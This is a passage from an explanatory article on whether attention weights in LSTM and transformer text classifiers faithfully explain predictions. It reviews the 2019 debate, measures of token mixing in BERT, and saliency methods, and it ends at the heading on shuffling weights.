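# Whether attention weights can vary independently of the encoder representations they weight

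## Attention weights, encoder states and the claim that weights explain predictions

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that turns a sequence of vectors into a single vector by taking a weighted average. In a network that processes text, each vector belongs to one position in the text, and the network computes new weights for every input. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Because each weight corresponds to a particular word, the weights seem to show which words mattered. Researchers have read them that way since 2014, when attention appeared in machine translation, and have argued since 2019 over whether this reading is sound. Much of the argument is about whether the weights can be changed without changing the vectors. It is unclear in what sense this is possible, because the network computes the weights from the same vectors it averages.

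### From words to a prediction

Most of the early evidence concerns a text classifier that is small by present standards. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe it in *Attention is not Explanation*. A lookup table first replaces each of the T input words with a vector, its word embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then reads the embeddings and produces a new vector for each position. These new vectors, h_1 to h_T, are the encoder states.

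The usual encoder in this literature is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes text one word at a time and updates a running state from the previous state and the new word, with learned gates that control how much it keeps. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM left to right and another right to left, and joins their states at each position, so the joined state h_t can carry information from any word in the text. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced attention to translation, describes each state as covering the whole input with a strong focus on the words around its own position.

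Next comes a scoring function φ, which compares each encoder state with a query vector Q and returns a number. What the query is depends on the task. In question answering it encodes the question; in translation it is the state of the decoder, the part that writes the output, just before the next word. A plain classifier has no question to encode, so Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, let training find one fixed vector, which they compare to a standing query for the informative word. Two scoring functions are common:

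Additive: φ(h_t, Q) = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

Scaled dot-product: φ(h_t, Q) = (h_t · Q) / √m

Here v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters and m is the number of dimensions in a state. The additive form is a neural network with one hidden layer. The dot product has no parameters of its own and measures how closely the state and query point in the same direction. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) explain that the divisor keeps scores from becoming too large. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m, and very large scores would leave almost no gradient for training.

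A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, the weighted sum of the states gives the context vector c, and an output layer with parameters θ turns c into a prediction:

α_t = exp(φ(h_t, Q)) / Σ_s exp(φ(h_s, Q))

c = Σ_t α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(θ · c)

θ · c is the logit, or raw score, and σ converts it into a probability. The encoder states are used twice, once to compute the attention scores that determine the weights and once as the vectors that the weights multiply. The output layer receives only c, so two sets of weights that give the same c must give the same prediction. Two different context vectors must also give the same prediction if they have the same dot product with θ.

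### What changes in a transformer

Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent encoder and built a network, the transformer, out of attention layers. In their self-attention layers every position issues a query of its own. The layer multiplies each incoming state by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys set the weights, and the values are what the layer averages:

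Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V stack the vectors of all positions into matrices and d_k is the length of a key. This loosens the tie between scoring and averaging a little, because the scored vector (the key) and the averaged vector (the value) are now different projections. Both still come from the same state, though, so a change in that state generally changes both.

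Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The original transformer had 6 encoder layers and 8 heads per layer, with each head working on 64-dimensional vectors. A layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds its own input to the result through a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Because of the residual connection, a word's vector can reach later layers by a path that no attention weight describes. The transformer's output layer is therefore not restricted to a single weighted average, unlike the output layer of the LSTM classifier.

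The LSTM classifier yields one attention distribution per prediction, which fits in a single heatmap, but a transformer yields many. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) count 160,000 for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, one of Meta's open language models, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each. A common shortcut they mention for BERT, a widely used transformer encoder, is to take only the final layer's weights from the special classification token to all the other tokens and pool them across heads. This discards nearly all the attention weights the model computed. Some newer models also share keys and values between heads. According to the specifications that Dangal and Shakya (2026) give for LLaMA-3.2-1B in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, each layer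 has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads applies four different sets of weights to the same value vectors.

### How weights became heatmaps

The practice of using attention weights as explanations began with translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal, but where French reverses the English word order, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", they followed the reversed order. Bahdanau and colleagues took the grid to show which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. The grid was persuasive because a bilingual reader could check it against what the words mean.

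Classification offers no such check, since there is one label and perhaps hundreds of words. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", and named translation and summarisation. Three years later, Jain and Wallace quoted only the first half of that sentence as the common view in the field, and the claim without the qualification was indeed common by then.

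Yang and colleagues had already made this claim for document classification, writing that attention weights give insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Their network has one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences of the document. They printed restaurant reviews with sentence weights in red and word weights in blue, and multiplied each word weight by the square root of its sentence's weight so that heavily weighted words in low-weight sentences stayed faintly visible. They also showed that the weight on "good" tends to be low in one-star reviews and rises with the rating. This is evidence that the weights respond to context, but the plots could not show whether the predicted ratings depended on the weights.

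Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, then applied attention over a convolutional encoder to pick out the passage of a clinical note that supported each of thousands of diagnosis and treatment codes, and a physician judged the passages. Freeman (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, highlighted the turns of a conversation that had led a classifier to call in a human representative. Sometimes the weights were uniform at the moment of escalation, so no turn stood out in the heatmap. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (2020) still described attention weights as a popular means of interpretation, usually in the form of one heatmap per document.

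Researchers have continued to use attention weights as explanations in models that came after the LSTM. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a classifier that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and offers its attention scores over sentences as a partial explanation. It tests the scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) studies mistakes by comparing the share of attention from the prompt's last token to a false claim when a language model answers correctly and when it errs. The share was higher on wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine, both before and after adjusting for the claim's length. Finding a correlation across many questions is a more modest use of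 attention than highlighting the words behind one decision. In physics, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) uses attention maps and refers to a consensus that they supply at least "an" explanation, if not "the" explanation. "Consensus" is too strong a word, because Dangal and Shakya, writing in July 2026, call the matter contested, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the visualisation tools with a warning that attention scores may fail to identify explanations.

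The claim that attention weights explain predictions caught on with little testing. One reason may be that, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, the weights form explicit maps between words that resemble human reading patterns, whereas the states of a recurrent network are opaque. They add that people rarely stated the underlying assumption. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) calls it the "attention interpretability assumption", meaning that weights can be read as importance or as flow of information. For a heatmap of words, this assumption has two parts. The encoder state at each position must mostly represent the word there, because the weight belongs to the state but the heatmap assigns it to the word. A large weight must also mean a large effect on the output.

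### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two properties people want in an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness, and most later work uses its definitions. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Either can occur without the other. For example, a separate program trained to write sensible-sounding reasons for a classifier's decisions would produce plausible explanations that might not be faithful.

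Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks right but misdescribes the model. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by how well people perform with the explanation. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. By the same logic, the physician who rated passages for Mullenbach and colleagues was measuring plausibility. Deleting the top-scoring sentences, as in the statute classifier, comes closer to a test of faithfulness because the result depends on the model's behaviour.

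On this account, a heatmap is a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision, and that claim can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg do not exempt attention just because it is part of the model. They hold that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must also be verified. They also think researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and a critic who looks hard enough will always find a counterexample.

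The dispute over attention began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), left the encoder out of their analysis and asked only whether the weights rank the encoder states by importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objecting, among other things, that a model's attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model. By 2022 there was enough follow-up work for a survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*, by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues.

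### An example with three words

Suppose a classifier reads the three-word review "superb acting, slow" and has to decide whether it is positive. The logit is θ · Σ α_t h_t, which equals Σ α_t (θ · h_t). Each encoder state h_t therefore has a fixed contribution θ · h_t, and the logit is the average of these contributions weighted by α_t. Let the three contributions be 3, 1 and −1.

| | superb | acting | slow | logit |
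|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the encoder state | 3 | 1 | −1 | |
| Weights the model computed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| First alternative | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Second alternative | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.6 |

All three rows of weights give a logit of 1.6, or a probability of about 0.83 that the review is positive, but their heatmaps differ a good deal. The model's own weights are highest on "superb", followed by "acting". In the first alternative, "acting" has the most weight and "slow" disappears from the heatmap. In the second, "superb" has the most weight, followed by "slow", and "acting" disappears.

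These alternatives are the two ends of a continuous range. The three weights must satisfy two equations (they sum to 1, and they produce 1.6), which leaves one free direction. If "superb" has weight a, then "acting" has 1.3 − 2a and "slow" has a − 0.3. Since no weight can be negative, a must lie between 0.3 and 0.65, so the output does constrain the weights and rules out any set that gives "superb" no weight. But the constraint weakens quickly as texts get longer. An average film review in the IMDb collection, one of the standard test sets, has 179 tokens, and the same two equations leave 177 free directions.

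Researchers need one measure for how far the output moves and another for how far the weights move. Both sides of the 2019 dispute use the same pair. Total variation distance (TVD) compares two output distributions over the possible labels:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 to 1, and with two labels it is the size of the change in the probability of either one. In the example, it is 0 for both alternatives. Putting all the weight on "superb" would raise the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.95, for a TVD of 0.12.

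Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of attention weights by way of their average, ᾱ = (α₁ + α₂)/2:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when no word has weight in both sets. Each alternative in the table is about 0.12 from the model's own weights, and the two are about 0.40 from each other. JSD does not account for rank. The alternative that gives a new word the highest weight and the one that keeps "superb" highest are equally far from the original, although a person looking at the heatmaps would probably find the change in the top word more striking.

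### Three senses of "vary independently"

The table shows that other weights would give the same output, but not where those weights could come from. That question can be understood in at least three ways.

**(a)** One can always set the weights by hand while the encoder states stay fixed, by replacing the computed weights with any non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and rerunning the output layer. The informative result is therefore how much the output changes, and for "superb acting, slow" some replacements leave it unchanged. Jain and Wallace use this sense of independence.

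**(b) Could the model's own scoring function produce other weights from the same states?** With its trained parameters, the function returns exactly one set of weights for a given query and set of states. Other weights are reachable only if a different setting of those parameters can produce them while the states stay fixed. Some weights are unreachable under any setting. A softmax never returns an exact zero, so the function can approach (0.3, 0.7, 0) but not produce it. Two positions with identical encoder states always get identical weights. The same parameters also apply to every text, so a change that shifts weight to "acting" in this review will shift weights in other reviews too. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention module might score their hand-picked weights as unlikely.

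**(c) Could a retrained model attend differently and predict the same?** Retraining may change everything, including the encoder. A second model might give the three states contributions of 1, 2 and 1 and weight them (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which also makes 1.6. These weights are reachable, since the model computed them. But the encoder states changed along with the weights, so the example doesn't show that weights can vary independently of the states. It shows only that a model's predictions do not determine its weights.

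A yes to (a) does not imply a yes to (b), and a yes to (c) does not show what the original states would have permitted. The three also bear on faithfulness in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumptions behind such tests without defending them. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, and they connect this assumption with Jain and Wallace's input-by-input search for alternative weights. Comparing two whole models requires a stronger assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is hard to accept, since two people can get every sum right by different methods. If a retrained model does reach the same answers by different reasoning, a faithful explanation of it should differ from a faithful explanation of the original.

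## How much an encoder state depends on the word at its position

An attention heatmap over words is only as reliable as the match between each encoder state and the word at its position. LSTMs and transformers pass information between positions, so much of the content of a state may come from other words. Both sides of the 2019 dispute accepted this but disagreed about how much it matters, and neither had measured it directly.

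### What mixing does to a heatmap

In the "superb acting, slow" example, the contributions are 3, 1 and −1 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the state at "acting" contributes 1 only because "superb" comes just before it, then "superb" adds 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 to the logit, "slow" subtracts 0.2, and "acting" adds nothing. The heatmap still ranks "acting" second, ahead of "slow", so it misleads about the words even though it shows the states' weights correctly.

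The same point holds for small changes in any word. If x_i is the embedding of word i and the weights stay fixed, the logit responds to a change in x_i as follows:

∂(θ · c)/∂x_i = Σ_t α_t ∂(θ · h_t)/∂x_i

The sum has a term for every position t whose state depends on word i. If the encoder does not mix information across positions, only the term for position i remains, and the attention weight at i multiplies the word's whole effect. Otherwise, part of that effect passes through the states at other positions and is multiplied by their weights.

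Jain and Wallace suspected that their results arose because attention weights are computed from states that any word may have influenced, then displayed over the original words. They warned that a complex encoder "may entangle inputs in the hidden space". Wiegreffe and Pinter remark in a footnote that the input word typically has a noticeable effect on its encoder state. They had in mind some question-answering examples in which the alternative weights fell on a different word of the right type, as one would expect if states still reflect their words. The two remarks are compatible, because a word can have a noticeable effect on its state and still account for only a small part of it.

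### Comparing weights with gradients and deletions

As evidence, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes. The leave-one-out measure is the total variation distance between the model's outputs with and without the word. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by each importance measure, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and a τ of 0 means that the rankings agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance.

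They did this for a BiLSTM and for a much simpler encoder, which they call "average". The average encoder passes each word embedding separately through one linear layer and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), so each state depends only on the word at its position. The table gives mean values of τ, with a range where the results differ by class.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
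|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb (sentiment of whole reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| AG News (business or world news) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (type, from hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
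| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

On SST, about 70% of word pairs have the same order by attention weight as by gradient with the BiLSTM, against about 85% with the simple encoder. On 20 Newsgroups the figures are about 55% and 83%, so the BiLSTM's agreement there is barely better than chance. With leave-one-out scores instead of gradients, the simple encoder's τ is also higher, by about 0.375 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticized much of the rest of the paper, found this experiment convincing.

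The results fit the mixing hypothesis, but the simple encoder has a built-in advantage. In the equation above, its gradient for word i is α_i times a factor that depends on the word, so the attention weight is already part of the importance score it is supposed to match. Leave-one-out has the same property. Deleting word i from the simple model changes the logit by

α_i / (1 − α_i) × (θ · c − θ · h_i)

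which also grows with α_i. High agreement is therefore close to automatic when an encoder doesn't mix words. It shows that the weights belong to the words, which is the point of the comparison, but it isn't separate evidence that the simple model's weights are good explanations.

The comparison also doesn't isolate mixing, because the two models were trained separately and learned different weights. LSTM states tend to resemble one another (a property that conicity measures), and this could weaken the link between weights and importance in addition to any effect of mixing. On the question-answering tasks, the simple encoder is also markedly less accurate, so the comparison is between a model that can do the task and one that does it badly.

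### Blocking the gradient at the attention layer

Jain and Wallace made one choice in the gradient calculation that bears on whether weights can vary independently. A word affects the output both through the states and through the weights, so the full derivative has a term for each:

∂(θ · c)/∂x_i = Σ_t α_t ∂(θ · h_t)/∂x_i + Σ_t (θ · h_t) ∂α_t/∂x_i

They blocked the gradient at the attention layer, which removes the second sum. If "not" influences a prediction mainly by increasing the attention weight on the next word, this calculation misses that influence. They acknowledge that the block treats attention as a separate input to the network. They chose it because a heatmap displays one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how the output responds to each word with the weights fixed at those values.

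That is a sensible way to test a heatmap, though it assumes the separation that Wiegreffe and Pinter reject. The block probably does not explain the low correlations, because the BiLSTM's correlations with leave-one-out scores are about as low. Leave-one-out involves no such block, since the model recomputes its states and weights after each deletion.

### Long tails of unimportant words

A more serious problem is that Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which make 15,931 pairs. If only ten words matter to the prediction, about 89% of the pairs compare two words that don't matter. Attention weights that ranked the ten important words perfectly and put the other 169 in random order would then have a τ of only about 0.11, even though someone looking at the heatmap would call it excellent.

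Jain and Wallace concede that unimportant words may lower τ, but they doubt that this explains their results, for two reasons. First, the same unimportant words are present when gradients are compared with leave-one-out scores, yet these two measures agree with each other much better than either agrees with the BiLSTM's weights, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average (SNLI is the exception). Second, the simple encoder gets high correlations on the same texts.

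Neither reason settles the matter. Gradients and deletions both measure a word's effect on the output, so they can agree about the order of tiny effects that attention weights don't track. In the simple encoder, the weight is a factor in every word's importance, so by construction the two rankings agree well even among the least important words. The low τ for the BiLSTM shows that the rankings differ somewhere, but not that they differ among the few words a reader would notice. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement might be strong for the top few words only, and that it would be hard to decide how many to count.

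*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how misleading τ can be. Six explanation methods were applied to the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Most highlighted roughly the same words, and all but one highlighted "technically", yet the average τ between the methods was 0.01.

### Recovering words from BERT's states

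Transformers have more opportunity to mix information across words, because every layer can bring in information from other positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied this mixing in the standard 12-layer BERT model. They point out that many papers describe attention between words, when the weights connect states that are already mixtures of words. The paper's theorem about when attention weights are unique is a separate result.

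They first tested whether the original word can be recovered from the state at its position. They call a state identifiable if some function maps it back to its own input vector. They trained a function to predict the input vector from the state, then checked which input vector in the same sentence was nearest to the prediction. The recovery rate is the share of tokens whose own input vector was the nearest. The data were 408 pairs of sentences with 58 tokens on average, so guessing would succeed about 1.7% of the time. No sentence appeared in both training and test data.

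Searching for the input vector nearest to the state, with no trained function, recovered tokens well up to layer 4, after which recovery fell steadily. Recovery fell much less with a trained linear map and cosine distance, which still recovered 93% of tokens at layer 12. Cosine distance worked better than ordinary distance, which suggests that a state's direction carries most of the information about the word's identity. BERT also encodes identity differently at different depths. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while a map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and generally did even better on earlier layers. Brunner and colleagues had far less success recovering neighbouring words from a state.

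This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's footnote, at least for BERT. But the test is fairly easy, because the function only has to pick the right vector from a few dozen. Position may also help, since each input vector encodes the token's position as well as the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position helps much, citing earlier work that found BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

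No recovery test can show how much of a state comes from the word at its position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never give the same state at the last position of a standard decoder-only transformer (the kind behind most chatbots, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions). The parameter settings that allow a collision have probability zero under ordinary random initialisation, and gradient descent does not lead into them. Billions of comparisons on six language models turned up no collision. In principle, one could therefore recover every word of the prompt from the last state, but that state can't mainly reflect each of them. Recovery with a linear map is a stricter test, because the information has to be in an accessible form, but it has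 the same limit.

### The word's own share of its state

To measure that, Brunner and colleagues developed Hidden Token Attribution. For the state e_j at position j in layer l, they take its derivative with respect to each input vector x_i in turn. The length of that derivative (its L2 norm) indicates how strongly the state responds to a small change in word i. Dividing by the total over all words gives a share:

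c_ij = ‖∂e_j / ∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j / ∂x_k‖

The shares for a state sum to 1, and c_jj is the share of the word at the state's own position. If the encoder did not mix information across positions, c_jj would be 1.

| After layer | Median share of the word's own input | States to which another word contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A single layer reduces the word's own share to less than a third, and the share keeps falling with depth. The word is still usually the largest single contributor, and in the first three layers it always is. Its final share of 10.7% looks small partly because the total is divided among so many tokens. The other 57 or so tokens share the remaining 89.3%, about 1.6% each, so the word at the position contributes nearly seven times as much as the average other token.

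For 30% of tokens at layer 12, another word contributes more to the state than the original word does, but the recovery test fails for only 7%. So for at least 23% of tokens, the original word can be recovered from the state even though another word contributes more to it.

By the last layer, mixing has left nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a larger share of their own states than determiners, prepositions and pronouns have. The content mixed in from other words comes mostly from nearby ones, although distant words contribute more in the later layers. In one sentence, most of the context in the state over "he" came from "said", and the state over "long" included content from "term", the other half of "long-term". Weight on a content word in a heatmap will therefore often reflect information from that word or the phrase around it. The special classification token is an exception, because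 its content comes from around the boundary between the two sentences.

These shares are based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the state is to a small change. That may differ from how much the word contributed to the state. Adding up lengths also ignores the possibility that several influences cancel out. The percentages are therefore best read as comparisons between layers and between words.

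People often read attention only from BERT's final layer, where the weight on a position is the least reliable guide to the weight on the word there. An attention layer averages the vectors it receives. The weights in layer 1 apply to input vectors that have not yet mixed, while those in layer 12 apply to the output of layer 11, where the main contributor to about 30% of the states is a word at another position.

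### Mixing in current language models

In BERT, the input token became harder to identify with depth, but more recent work has found a less regular pattern in other models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input token from the state at its position in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models that turn text into vectors for search. The probes had to choose from the model's whole vocabulary, which is harder than choosing from the tokens in one sentence. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, reached its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

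They also found that a word can still affect the vectors when a probe fails to identify it. In a separate test, they compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something else. A model failed if its vectors placed the original sentence closer to the similarly worded one than to the paraphrase. Failures were most common in roughly the same middle layers where the probes did worst, so the words were still affecting the vectors there, in a form the probes could not detect. How well a probe identifies a word therefore does not measure how much the state depends on it.

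Other studies measure how much information states take from the context. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 262,144 sentences to estimate the entropy of the states in Llama 3.2-1B, a measure of how much information they carry, at positions from the 1st token to the 1,024th. Within a layer, entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. In deeper layers, entropy is higher and levels off later, which suggests that deeper states draw on a longer stretch of text.

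Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use the size of the derivative of one position's final state with respect to another position's input. This is nearly the same quantity as Hidden Token Attribution, but without dividing by the total. To estimate it in Gemma 7B, they replaced a single word, for example "greatest" with "best", and tracked how the states changed at other positions and layers. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. Language models often put most of their attention on that token (almost 80% in a typical prompt for Llama 405B), and Barbero and colleagues argue that this slows mixing by drawing attention away from the other words. If they are right, the large weights that look useless in a heatmap help keep the other states dependent on the words at their positions.

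*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) defines a mixing score, computed from attention weights alone, that is high when a position spreads its attention widely and low when it concentrates on one place. A low score does not show whether a head brings in information from other words. A head scores low if it attends only to its own position, which adds nothing from other words, but also if it attends only to the previous token, which brings in another word every time.

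Intervention experiments better show where a word's influence on the output lies at a given depth, which is what a heatmap reader wants to know. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that contain a starting month. Altering the state at the month's position had the dominant effect in the early layers, but altering the state at the final position had the dominant effect in roughly the last third of the layers. By then, the model had apparently moved the relevant information from the month's position to the end of the prompt. A late-layer heatmap with little weight on the month would be accurate about the states, but a reader could easily misread it as showing that the month was irrelevant.

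In decoder-only models, a state can contain information about earlier words but not later ones. The first word's state therefore contains no information about other words at any layer, while the state at the last position can draw on the whole text. This makes a weight near the start of a prompt a more reliable measure of attention to the word at that position than the same weight near the end.

### The case for saliency methods

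If encoder states mix information from several words, one response is to stop using attention weights to explain the role of individual words. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe that most work on attention as explanation is meant to find which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods are designed for this purpose and score each word by tracing its influence from the input embedding to the output. An attention weight describes only one point along the way, after mixing may have occurred. Bastings and Filippova conclude that no argument for attention is possible for this goal and this user.

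They describe several kinds of saliency method. Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in the output, much as leave-one-out does. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes its value back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Gradient methods start from the derivative of the output f with respect to a word's embedding x_i. Its length alone gives only sensitivity, so gradient×input multiplies it by the embedding to estimate what the word actually contributed:

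∇_{x_i} f(x) · x_i

Integrated gradients corrects for the fact that a well-trained model's gradient can be close to zero even for a word that matters. It averages the gradient over m steps between a neutral baseline b, such as all zeros, and the real input:

(x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_{x_i} f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

None of these methods needs much compute, and most need at most one forward and one backward pass, or a modest number of them. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is gradient×input without the sign.

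The argument from mixing is sound, since a method that covers the whole path from input to output does not need each encoder state to match its word. But it doesn't follow that existing saliency methods are accurate. The best reply to Bastings and Filippova builds on two problems they admit. Some of these methods are unreliable, and deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so that the output changes because the text is unusual.

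Neely and colleagues compared five saliency methods with each other and with attention. On IMDb reviews with a BiLSTM, the results support Bastings and Filippova. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely (τ = 0.73), while attention's agreement with each of the five methods was at most 0.25. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed at only 0.14, and Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, agreed at only 0.11. Attention, traced back through the layers using attention rollout, agreed with DeepLIFT at 0.25, better than integrated gradients did. A developer who follows the advice to use saliency methods on a transformer still has to choose between methods that produce very different results.

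Disagreement between methods does not show which one is wrong, and long tails can distort τ here as much as they could for Jain and Wallace. Neely and colleagues recommend abandoning rank correlation and having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. This would test whether the explanations are plausible, but a developer needs to know whether they are faithful.

A better test uses cases where the correct explanation is known. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests five language models on short passages that contradict what the models learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight it. The paper then measures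 how much the top five highlight scores reduce uncertainty about whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

Deleting words one at a time reduced the uncertainty by about 20%, though the reduction varied a lot between models and datasets. Integrated gradients reduced it by only about 9%, as did the attention weights of the most influential head in the last layer. MechLight searches all layers for the head whose output most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, then displays that head's attention weights. It reduced the uncertainty by 16.5%. When there were two competing passages and the question was which one the model had used, MechLight did best, with a reduction of about 25% compared with 18% for deletion. Every method got worse as the passages grew longer.

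These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that no argument for attention is possible. Integrated gradients did poorly even though it covers the whole path, while raw attention weights did well once the researchers had chosen the right head. But to choose that head, they had to trace each head's effect on the output and know both candidate answers in advance, and someone reading an ordinary heatmap usually doesn't know those answers. The task may also suit attention unusually well. To answer "Ankara", a model has to copy a word from the passage, so the state the chosen head attends to must still encode that word. A sentiment classifier doesn't have to copy a word, so it can move its evidence to any position the output layer can use.

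## Changing the weights while the encoder states stay fixed

Mixing affects the step from words to encoder states, but Jain and Wallace's best-known experiments concern the next step, from states to prediction. They kept each text's states fixed and set the weights by hand. They argued that if a prediction stays the same after a drastic change in the weights, a heatmap of the original weights poorly explains why the model made that prediction.

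### The argument and its opening example

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, then very different weights over the same states should give a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights give almost the same prediction.
3. For those texts, the weights therefore do not uniquely explain the prediction.

Jain and Wallace open with a film review that the model gives a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention heatmap highlights "waste", from "what a waste of time". But different attention weights, mainly on "was", also give 0.01. Jain and Wallace conclude that the heatmap is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible.

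I have doubts about this example because an encoder state can contain information from other words. "Was" comes before "waste" in the review, so the right-to-left half of the BiLSTM could have carried information about "waste" back to the state at "was". Both heatmaps would then give weight to states that contain information about "waste". That would make the second heatmap less of an alternative to the first than it appears, though it would not justify reading either heatmap as a display of which words matter.

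The conclusion in step 3 is also weaker than the claim in the title *Attention is not Explanation*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates only the weaker claim, that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention. The title's claim also requires the premise that an explanation is faithful only if no other explanation fits the output equally well. Looking back in 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe list the experiments under the heading "uniqueness", a fair name for what the experiments test.

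### Shuffling the weights

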